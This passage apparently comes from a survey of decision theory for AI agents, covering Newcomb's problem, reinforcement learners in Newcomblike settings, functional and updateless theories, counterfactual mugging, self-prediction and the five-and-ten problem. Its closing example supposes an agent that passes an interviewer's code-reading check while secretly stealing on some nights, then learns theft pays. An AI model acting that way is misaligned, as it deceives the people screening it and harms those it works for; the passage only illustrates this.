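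Training can push language models in the same direction. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that reinforcement learning on these dilemmas, in which the players reason alike, pushed the model Kimi K2.6 towards defecting. The training also affected the model's answers to abstract questions. In 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as before to judge causal decision theory correct.

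An algorithm can avoid the problem by comparing policies instead of actions. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* does this, and it found the best policies in Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and the coordination game. But it had an advantage over Bell and colleagues' learners because it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start.

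### Learners that never settle

Value-based learners may not converge. Suppose the man in Damascus gets 10 for surviving and stays with probability p, and Death waits there with the same probability. The average payoff is 10(1 − p) for staying and 10p for fleeing. These are equal only at p = 0.5, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an average payoff of 5.

An ε-greedy learner can't converge to an even split of probability between staying in Damascus and fleeing, because it takes the action with the highest estimate except in a small and shrinking fraction of rounds, when it explores. It stays until the estimate for staying drops, then flees until the estimate for fleeing drops, and so on.

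A softmax learner does better, because it gives similar probabilities to actions with similar estimates. A setting called the temperature controls how similar these probabilities are, and the learner lowers it over time. Bell and colleagues tested this on a version in which a man who meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5. The only ratifiable policy, and the best one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, run at least 20,000 times for each cooling schedule, the learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

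Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three actions and a single ratifiable policy, an even mix of all three. Near that mix, an action's reward rises with how often the agent takes it, so any small imbalance grows. Once any action's probability falls below 1/4, each action's reward depends instead on how often the agent takes the next action in a cycle.

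"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that a learner's policy almost surely never converges in the Repellor Problem under three conditions. The learner must keep exploring and use the same learning rate for every action. Also, whenever two actions' probabilities approach positive limits, the difference between those probabilities must become infinitely large relative to the difference between the actions' estimated values. A softmax learner meets this last condition as its temperature approaches zero. The policy could settle only at an even mix of the actions, but near that mix a tiny difference in estimated values produces a much larger difference in behaviour, which the payoffs then reinforce.

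The Repellor Problem is artificial, but a simpler game seems to have the same effect. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the agent plays against an opponent with the same policy and gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five simulated runs, an ε-greedy learner kept switching between the three moves, and each phase lasted longer than the one before. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that neither type of learner converges in this game, and that for the ε-greedy learner even the overall proportions of rock, paper and scissors don't converge.

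They proved some limits on these long-run proportions for learners that nearly always take the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner takes each of several actions a lasting share of the time, then always taking any one of them must be as good as always taking any other. Staying and fleeing satisfy this requirement, since a man who always does either one meets Death. One-boxing and two-boxing don't, because always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5.

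A learner can still one-box almost all the time even if its policy never converges. Suppose it estimates each action's value by that action's average past reward, and after one-boxing for a long time, its estimate for one-boxing is very close to 10. It then tries two-boxing for the first time and gets 15, so it switches to two-boxing. The predictor reads the new policy and leaves the opaque box empty. After two rewards of 5, the average for two-boxing falls to about 8.3, and the learner goes back to one-boxing. These lapses become rarer if the learner explores less over time. But if it had started by two-boxing, it would probably have continued, because each time it tried one-boxing it would have gotten nothing.

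### Predictors that respond to actions

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent this version. Each action has a fixed distribution of rewards, whatever the agent's policy. With prizes of 10 and 5 and an accuracy of 90%, taking one box pays 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, and taking both pays 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6. A value-based learner that tries both actions often enough will learn to take one box. It would learn to take both boxes only if the predictor's accuracy were below 75%.

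*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested ordinary learners, including SARSA, on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The learners learned the action with the highest expected utility in both, as one would expect when each action has a stable average reward.

The difference between the two kinds of predictor affects an argument for one-boxing that starts from how an agent could learn that a predictor is reliable. If the agent learns this from experience, it must have met the predictor many times and seen that one-boxing went with a full box. It will then come to treat one-boxing as the way to get the million, even if something else physically causes the money to be there. This argument works if the contents of the box varied with the agent's individual actions. But if they varied only with its policy, the agent would have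 seen that, under any given policy, taking two boxes paid more than taking one.

Repeated play can also give a causal decision theorist a reason to one-box. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its previous choice, taking both boxes gains 5 now but loses 10 in the next round. One-boxing is better if the discount factor γ satisfies 10γ > 5, meaning the agent values a reward in the next round more than half as much as the same reward now. With the original prizes, γ only has to be above 0.001. The current choice affects the next round's box, so this reasoning doesn't require backward influence.

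This reason disappears in the last round, when there is no next box to fill. A predictor that foresees this will leave the last box empty whatever the agent does in the second-to-last round, so one-boxing gains nothing in that round either. The same reasoning extends back to the first round. The reason also disappears if the predictor ignores the agent's past choices and reads its code before each round, unless one-boxing today changes the code that the predictor will read tomorrow.

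## Evaluating whole policies rather than single actions

An agent can look for the best action while holding its existing policy fixed. It can instead forecast what would happen under each candidate policy and adopt the one with the best forecast. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that compares policies this way always one-boxes, because the forecast for each policy includes the predictor's response to it.

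### The next action or the whole plan as evidence

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, evidential decision theory splits into two theories, which Everitt and colleagues call action-evidential and policy-evidential. Let h be the history, a the next action, e the percept that follows it, and π the policy the agent plans to follow. The action-evidential value of a is

V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

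and the policy-evidential value is

V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a, π from the next step on) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)].

In both formulas, V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing to follow π after seeing e. The agent calculates it the same way, working backward from the last step of its lifetime.

The formulas differ only in the probability they assign to the next percept. An action-evidential agent updates on its next action, while a policy-evidential agent also updates on what it would do later, even in situations that may never arise. Later actions can be evidence about a hidden state, as tomorrow's trip was evidence about the driver's habit, and an agent that has already planned those actions can use that evidence now.

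Everitt and colleagues show how evaluating policies and evaluating single actions can disagree by adding a doctor to the kitten problem. The agent is 50% likely to have the parasite. It can first see the doctor, which lowers its utility by 4 and removes any risk of illness. If it stays at home and is infected, the illness lowers its utility by 10. Of the infected agents that stay at home, 80% fall ill at once. The other 20%, and all the healthy agents, meet a kitten. Petting the kitten adds 1 to utility, and as before, 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones pet it.

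Out of 100 agents that stay at home, 40 therefore fall ill at once and 60 meet a kitten. Of those 60, 42 leave the kitten alone, and only 2 of the 42 are infected. Both kinds of evidential agent would leave the kitten alone, but they value staying at home differently:

- The action-evidential agent expects a 40% chance of falling ill at once and a 60% chance of meeting a kitten, after which it would be 2/42 likely to be infected. Staying at home is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (2/42) × (−10), or about −4.3. Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so it goes.
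- The policy-evidential agent counts only the agents that act as it plans to. In the formal version, agents that fall ill at once also take a second action, a "yes" or "no" that has no effect, and half of them choose "no", as the policy prescribes. That leaves 20 + 2 + 40 = 62 agents, of which 22 are infected. Staying at home is worth (22/62) × (−10), or about −3.5, so it stays.

The disagreement depends on that meaningless second action. Without it, all 40 agents that fell ill at once would count as following the policy, because they never met a kitten to pet. Then 42 of the 82 remaining agents would be infected, staying home would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. Conditioning on a policy in this way only rules out histories that contradict it, so the result can depend on details that have no effect on anyone's health.

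Everitt and colleagues prove that under causal decision theory, an agent's forecast for the next percept is the same whether it intervenes on its next action or on every action it will ever take, because later actions set by intervention are not evidence about the present. But these interventions set the actions one by one, and the agent would have to intervene on the policy itself to change whatever the predictor examined to make its prediction.

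### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues compare decision theories using diagrams called mechanised causal graphs, which have two layers. One layer contains ordinary variables, such as the agent's decision, the prediction and the payoff. The other contains a mechanism for each of these variables, which determines how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for a decision is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as its policy if it makes only one decision.

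In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision rule to the decision and to the mechanism for the prediction, which has an arrow to the prediction. The decision and the prediction both have arrows to the payoff. An agent can use this graph in three main ways:

- It can condition on the decision. One-boxing is evidence of a one-boxing rule, and therefore of a full box, so the agent takes one box.
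- It can intervene on the decision. This removes the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision is no longer evidence about the prediction, and the agent takes both boxes.
- It can intervene on the decision rule. This changes both the decision and the prediction, so the agent takes one box.

These methods give the driver evidential and causal forecasts for a route, and a forecast for a candidate habit.

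### Three theories that intervene on the policy

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes beliefs and observations and returns an action. An agent using this theory intervenes on the function, asking which output would have the best results everywhere the function is computed. Two working calculators will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent computes the same function as the agent, so if the agent imagines a different output, it must also imagine a different prediction.

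A parasite does no such computation, so a functional agent can take one box and still pet the kitten. Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking version of the problem, and they support the distinction by imagining a causal decision theorist who can bind herself in advance. She would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, but she wouldn't commit to not smoking, because that wouldn't make her any healthier. In Everitt and colleagues' version of the first commitment, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. A causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, because it then expects $700,000 instead of $501,000. An evidential agent refuses because it expects $990,000 without the contract.

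Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that must choose an output, given its own source code and a record of everything it has seen. Updateless decision theory grew out of this idea. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the theory evaluates an agent by its mapping from observations to actions, and the best mapping has the highest expected utility under the agent's prior beliefs.

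S. A. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes policy-based causal decision theory, which uses only physical causes. The expected utility of action a is

Σₑ P(e | do(policy = take a in this problem)) × u(e).

Here the policy is the earliest physical object that implements the agent's way of deciding. For an AI system, this would be its original source code, which a predictor could have read.

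The physical and functional theories can give different answers in a prisoner's dilemma between two programs with the same source code. Suppose each program gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, and a program that defects alone gets $1,001,000. Under the physical theory, an intervention that changes only how one program's code compiles leaves the other program the same, so defecting pays $1,000 more. A functional agent supposes that if the shared code's result changes, it changes in both programs, so the agent cooperates.

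### Newcomb's problem with a transparent box

When both boxes are transparent, the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that the agent would take just one box if it saw the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the four policies have the following values.

| If the million is there | If it is missing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
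| Take one box | Take one box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

An agent that has already seen the million gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Evidential and causal agents compare their actions at that point and take both, so their policy is worth $11,000.

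If the agent takes the full box as given, comparing policies doesn't help, because the policy of taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more. To find the best policy, the agent has to use the probabilities it had before it looked. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if it evaluates decision rules this way, and "updateful" if it evaluates actions given what the agent has seen. They combine this distinction with three ways of supposing an action or policy: conditioning, physical intervention and the logical intervention used in functional decision theory.

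| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

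The problem makes sense only if the predictor responds to the agent's rule. If it tried to forecast the action itself, it could not be accurate about an agent whose rule is to take one box only when the million is missing. If it forecast one-boxing, it would fill the box, and the agent would take both. If it forecast two-boxing, it would leave the box empty, and the agent would take only one.

### Counterfactual mugging

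In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first learns of this arrangement after the coin has landed tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth $0, so an updateless agent pays even after tails. Evidential and causal agents refuse after tails because paying then only loses $100, although they would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss.

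In Barnett's version, the agent pays $5 on tails and can win $1,000,000 on heads. Intervening on the policy doesn't determine what the agent should do. The policy existed before the toss, so the agent could evaluate it either with the coin fixed at tails or with the coin still random. Paying is worth −$5 in the first case and $499,997.50 in the second. Barnett argues that the agent should treat the coin as random, and more generally that it should ignore anything it learned after its policy originated and before it acts.

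Evaluating policies doesn't make the agent pay everyone who tells a similar story. A swindler might keep tossing the coin until it lands tails and then ask for the money. Barnett replies that this is a different problem, in which a policy of paying never wins anything, so the agent should refuse. A comment on Nesov's post describes a second predictor, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to agents who would refuse the first one. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and the original predictor otherwise, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p dollars, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

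The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical variant. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100 and gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. Agents that pay on both results gain $9,900 every time, and agents that refuse on both get nothing. But once the coin has landed, paying still has no effect on whether the agent receives the $10,000.

### When the best policy requires a bad action

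The main objection to evaluating policies is that the best policy can require an action that the agent knows will leave it worse off. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, though he accepts that nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with $1 million.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which the cost is much higher. A blackmailer can run a program that will cause an agent $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if it predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose it wrongly predicts this for 0.09% of agents that would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. A functional agent therefore refuses, even after the program has started and the agent knows that the blackmailer made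 a mistake. The agent then loses $1,000,000 when it could have lost $1,000.

They defend such policies by arguing that agents who have them do better on average. They also point out that many people already accept this reasoning in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will rescue him only if she believes his promise to pay her $1,000 in town. She has a 99% chance of correctly judging whether he is lying. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing, just as leaving the $1,000 box behind gains the agent nothing. But if death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a policy of paying costs him $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing costs him $990,000.

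They add that information should never make a rational agent expect to do worse. An evidential agent facing an opaque box would avoid looking inside, even if looking were free, because it knows that it would take both boxes afterwards. A functional agent has no reason to avoid looking.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if it is rational to commit to an action in advance, it is rational to act as though one had. Barnett gives a counterexample. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, but anyone who registered last year gets $100 off. Registering and then joining would have been the best plan. But suppose the agent can't remember whether it registered and assigns probability p to having done so. Joining is then worth 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 dollars, so the agent shouldn't join if p is below 0.5, even though joining was part of the best plan. Barnett's theory gives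 the right answer if last year's registration isn't part of the policy the agent is now choosing, so the agent first has to decide how much its policy covers.

### What else changes with the policy

An agent that supposes its policy is different must also decide what else would be different. This is hardest in functional decision theory, because logic determines a function's output. Supposing that the function returns "two boxes" when it returns "one box" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Barnett objects that in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could "prove" any utility value for the action it won't take.

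Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical difficulty. Mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be contradictory. But their formula requires a graph of what depends on the function's output, and they say that how to learn such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

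Physical interventions are easier to test than logical ones. MacDermott and colleagues note that a researcher could estimate the effects of an action by randomly assigning actions to similar agents, provided the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. Randomly assigning decision rules would do the same for policies. No one knows of a comparable experiment for logical interventions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that conditioning on the decision rule is probably an adequate substitute, since it seems to give different advice only in questionable cases such as the smoking lesion problem. Barnett prefers to intervene because of those cases. If infected agents are more likely to have a rule of petting kittens, having that rule is still evidence of infection.

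Barnett's own theory depends on where the policy begins. Suppose a professor writes an exact algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build a program from it. The policy is the writing on the whiteboard, which affects both programs, so they should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If the professor only tells the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happen to write the same algorithm, each program has a separate policy and should defect. Barnett admits that the line between a policy and what influences it can look arbitrary. If a lesion counted as part of the policy, a smoker would have to treat the lesion as something she could choose.

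### The cost of searching

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes an updateless agent that calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before it receives any input. The agent then follows the best mapping for the rest of its life, so it needs to do the calculation only once.

Even one such calculation is usually impossible. An agent with two actions and ten yes-or-no observations has 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, which is more than 10³⁰⁸. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that exact maximisation is unrealistic and expect approximate versions of the theories to have similar strengths and weaknesses.

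An agent can reduce the search by varying only its policy's response to the current observation. In the transparent-box problem, suppose the agent sees the million and thinks it would take both boxes with probability q if the million were missing. A policy of taking one box when the million is there is worth 990,000 + 10q dollars, and a policy of taking both is worth 10,010 + 990q. The first is higher for every q from 0 to 1, so the agent can choose without working out the rest of its policy. This shortcut can fail if the best response to one observation depends on the response to another.

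### Causal reasoning by an agent that may be a simulation

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) investigates whether a causal agent could arrive at the policy that is best when judged in advance by changing its beliefs about where it is. The predictor in Newcomb's problem might make its forecast by simulating the agent, in which case the simulated agent's choice affects what goes into the opaque box. If the agent thinks it is 50% likely to be the simulation, and cares about the real agent's money, one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing.

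The exact probability that the agent is the simulation matters when the predictor is less reliable. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads and simulates the agent on tails, which makes it 75% accurate. There is one agent on heads and two on tails, the real one and the simulation. "Halfing" keeps the probability of heads at 1/2, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirding" gives each of the three possible agents the same probability, so the chance is 1/3.

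With the usual prizes, the agent takes one box under either rule. But suppose the transparent box contains $400,000. In advance, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing is worth $650,000. Under thirding, a causal agent values one-boxing more than two-boxing by (1/3) × $1,000,000 − (2/3) × $400,000, or about $67,000, so it takes one box. Under halfing, it values one-boxing $50,000 less than two-boxing, so it takes both.

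Cooper and colleagues extend the idea to agents that resemble each other without being exact copies. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora decides twice, without remembering her first decision, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If she cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

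This formula is equivalent to Theodora running three simulations of Dorothea before each decision, then following the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise. Dorothea could be the real Dorothea or any of six simulations, and under generalised thirding she gives each a probability of 1/7. The best policy in advance is to cooperate with probability of about 0.88. Under that policy, the real Dorothea would gain 2 by defecting, while each simulation would gain her about 1/3 by cooperating. These gains balance because she is six times as likely to be a simulation, so she has no reason to change her policy.

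However, causal reasoning also lets her settle on always defecting. If all the other simulations defect, a single simulation can't change the majority, so it gains nothing by cooperating. Always defecting is worth about 2.08, compared with 2.19 for the best policy. The general result has the same limitation, because a causal agent can always accept the policy that is best in advance but may also be able to accept worse ones.

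Simulations can model the problem exactly only if the other agents' behaviour depends on the agent's policy through certain kinds of polynomial. For other continuous relationships, a series of simulation models can approximate the problem with increasing accuracy. If the relationship is also differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can assign suitable beliefs directly, using a rule they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. If the relationship is discontinuous, a tiny change in the agent's policy can cause a sudden jump in how others behave, and Cooper and colleagues show that no reasonable beliefs about location always work.

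## Forecasting the choice one is about to make

The driver reached her action-free forecast of 0.65 by treating the bridge and the tunnel as equally likely choices. Some philosophers argue that she can't assign probabilities to her own choices while she is still deciding between them. Philosophers who allow such probabilities face a different problem when an agent becomes certain of its choice.

### The claim that deliberation excludes prediction

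The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the claim:

- **Weak thesis:** an agent does not give a probability of 0 or 1 to any option it is choosing between.
- **Strong thesis:** an agent does not give any probability at all to the options it is choosing between.

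Both theses apply only to the choice the agent is making now. Other people can still forecast what it will do, and most defenders accept that the agent can forecast its own choices at other times.

The strong thesis also rules out some probabilities for events other than the agent's own choice. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. His probability that she will worry must then equal his probability that he will go to Iraq, so if he can't have a probability for going, he can't have one for her worrying either.

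The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent thinks that 99% of one-boxers find a full box and 99% of two-boxers find an empty one. It also thinks that 99% of full boxes go to one-boxers and 99% of empty boxes go to two-boxers. If p is its probability of one-boxing and q its probability that the box is full, then

q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) and p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q).

The only solution is p = q = 0.5, so these beliefs already include a forecast of the agent's own choice. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. Rabinowicz thinks the consequences are less serious, because an evidential agent needs only the probabilities of outcomes given actions, and it could have these without assigning probabilities to actions given outcomes or to the actions themselves.

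### The betting arguments

One way to measure a probability is to look for a fair bet. If an agent would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that costs 90 and pays 200 if it rains, its probability of rain is 90/200 = 0.45. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that this method fails for an agent's own actions. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent's probability for an event is its fair betting rate, the price of a fair bet divided by the prize.
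2. Whether an agent should bet on its own action depends on the net gain (the prize minus the price), not on the betting rate.
3. The agent therefore has no fair betting rate for its own action, and so no probability for it.

Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine and prefers white by 4 units of utility. If a bet that she will order red costs 10 and pays 15, she gains 5 by buying it and ordering red, which outweighs her preference for white. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, she would gain only 2, so she should decline it and order white. Both bets cost two-thirds of the prize, but she should take only the first.

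Rabinowicz objects that the second premise assumes the diner is certain to order red once she has bet on it, and the weak thesis rules out such certainty. The argument still works if she only thinks she would probably order red after betting on it. The offer of a bet then makes her more likely to order red, so it changes the probability it was supposed to measure.

He accepts this version but thinks it refutes the first premise instead of showing that she has no probability. Hájek agrees, and gives an example that doesn't involve a choice. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying. Nobody would infer from this that he has no degree of confidence about falling asleep.

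Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not influence the diner's choice. She agrees to a price for a bet on red before she has any idea whether she will have to buy it or sell it, so she has no new reason to prefer either wine. Suppose the prize is 200 and her probability of ordering red is 0.45. At a price of 80, she would expect to gain 10 as the buyer but lose 10 as the seller. If she judges the deal by the worse case, she will accept only a price of 90, which reveals her probability. People rarely have no idea which side they will be on, so the method has little practical use, but a probability can exist even if it is hard to measure.

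Levi's own argument also uses bets, but its conclusion rests on what principles of rational choice are for:

1. Probabilities that an agent uses to calculate expected utility are fair betting rates.
2. An agent that prefers option A to option B should pay any price up to the full prize for a bet on A, because it can accept the bet and choose A together. Its probability for A is therefore 1.
3. If an agent is certain that it won't choose an option, that option is not available to it.
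4. The best option is then the only one available, so principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out.
5. Principles of rational choice must sometimes rule out an available option.

He concludes that an agent should not assign probabilities to its options. He argues that such probabilities would be useless because the agent could not use them to calculate expected utility, but he doesn't claim that assigning them is contradictory.

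Rabinowicz challenges the second premise with the example of a motorist behind a slow vehicle. She is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if she isn't sure that she will change lanes, she had better not accelerate. Similarly, an agent may want to accept the bet and choose A, but not want the bet if it might choose B. Levi replies that the agent controls both whether it accepts the bet and which option it chooses, so it has no reason for doubt. But this assumes that the agent can be certain of acting on its preference. Hájek points out that even a rational agent may doubt that it will choose rationally, and that an agent without such doubts may still need time to work out which option is best.

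Hájek also questions the third premise. A diner who is certain that she will order red is still able to order white. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, similarly distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that the agent's decisions can't affect. If a genetic condition gives a patient a 30% chance of a terminal illness whatever she does, the outcome is uncertain, but she has no decision to make about it. Conversely, a woman may be certain that she will adopt a child because she trusts a friend who is confident that she will decide to. She still has to weigh the reasons and make the decision. The adoption depends on that decision, so she would be mistaken to treat it as fate.

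### Whether the probabilities are useful

Spohn also argued, more simply, that a theory of choice has no use for the probabilities of acts, because an agent chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act is. According to Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, James Joyce accepts part of this. He agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but he thinks that an agent's beliefs about what it will decide help to cause its decision. As an option comes to look better, the agent grows more confident of choosing it. That confidence is self-fulfilling, so it provides its own evidence, and the agent may ignore other evidence about what it is likely to do.

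Rabinowicz suggests a more practical use: an agent can save time by thinking less about options it will almost certainly reject. Probabilities for acts also explain why the man in Death in Damascus keeps changing his mind. Even a probability that is useless for a decision can still exist. Hájek points out that if the strong thesis were true, a diner who thought this afternoon that she was 50% likely to order red wine would lose that probability when she started to deliberate and regain one when she finished. Bayesian agents are supposed to change their probabilities only when they get new evidence, and starting to deliberate isn't evidence about which wine she will order.

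Liu and Price think the dispute is largely about words. They imagine an agent whose phone estimates the probabilities of its next actions from its past behaviour. The agent has probabilities for its acts while it deliberates if these estimates count as its own, but not if only a willingness to bet counts. They find that both sides agree on the more important point that an agent settles what it will do by deciding, not by weighing evidence about itself.

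The betting arguments therefore show only that bets are a poor way to measure these probabilities. Agents can still have them, and an artificial agent with a self-model has them by design. A harder problem arises when one of these probabilities reaches zero.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that is certain it won't take an action can't condition on that action, because it would have to divide by zero. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It should obviously take the $10. But suppose it has somehow become certain that it will take the $5:

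1. Its probability of taking the $10 is 0, so its probability of taking the $10 and ending up with nothing is also 0.
2. The laws of probability require only that P(nothing | takes $10) × 0 = 0. This is true whatever the first number is.
3. The agent can therefore believe, without contradicting itself, that it would end up with nothing if it took the $10.
4. It compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
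5. It receives $5, as it expected. It never sees what happens when it takes the $10, so it has no reason to revise its belief.

An agent can also reach the false belief through valid logic. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take $5 or $10 and knows both its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever amount it takes. The program spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one payoff and taking the $10 leads to a lower one. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Given enough time, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, although one would expect it to find none and take the $10.

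The explanation uses Löb's theorem: if a suitable formal system can prove "if sentence S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Here, S is the sentence "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The program will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the program takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is also true. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
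4. So if S is provable, S is true. The program's formal system can prove this by going through steps 1 to 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". S is true, but only because the program acts on it. A program that considers all such proofs, starting with the shortest, will take the $10 here, because the real payoffs are easy to prove. But if a programmer rewrites the same world in a more complicated way, the spurious proof can become the shortest.

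People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. That prediction is odd but harmless, because she still takes the better bill. The agent in the five-and-ten problem makes an equally odd prediction about taking the $10, so it takes the $5.

### Giving every action some probability

The obvious remedy is to have the agent's model give every action a probability above zero, as Everitt and colleagues do. They also assume that the agent's actual policy is deterministic and so never takes some of the actions, and they accept that the model differs from reality in this respect. Meulemans and colleagues add an equivalent condition, the "grain-of-uncertainty" property, to the requirements of a theorem on when an agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities in a universe that includes the agent itself.

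Such conditions make the forecast well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, and damage subtracts 100. The agent thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance of being damaged and going right. Given that it goes right, it must be damaged, so on the evidential reading going right is worth 10 − 100 = −90. The agent therefore keeps going left. Raising the probability of damage to one in a thousand would make no difference, because damage would still be the only reason it goes right.

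On the causal reading, the probability of damage stays at one in a million when the agent supposes that it goes right, so the right path should be worth almost 10. But to calculate that value, the agent needs a forecast for going right with undamaged circuits, and that combination has a probability of zero. Everitt and colleagues' condition would also make this forecast well defined, because the condition applies to each hidden state separately. The agent would still need some reason to fill in the correct value, and it can't learn that value from experience if it never goes right while undamaged.

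### Taking random actions

An agent can get the missing experience by occasionally acting at random. If it picks a bill at random in one round out of 100, it will sooner or later take the $10 and find that it is worth $10. This works only if the agent faces similar choices many times and can't predict when it is about to act randomly. If it could predict this, it could treat taking the $10 in a random round as a special case and learn nothing about taking it in an ordinary one. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the agent unpredictable to itself by having it do something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

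Even then, an action taken at random may have different results from the same action taken deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who would not steal. Suppose the job is worth 100 a night, a theft brings in another 20, and the interviewer accepts any applicant with less than a 5% chance of stealing on a given night. An agent that steals at random on 1% of nights gets the job. It earns 120 on those nights and 100 on the others, so it learns that stealing pays better. If it then decides to steal every night, the interviewer will turn it down and it will earn nothing.

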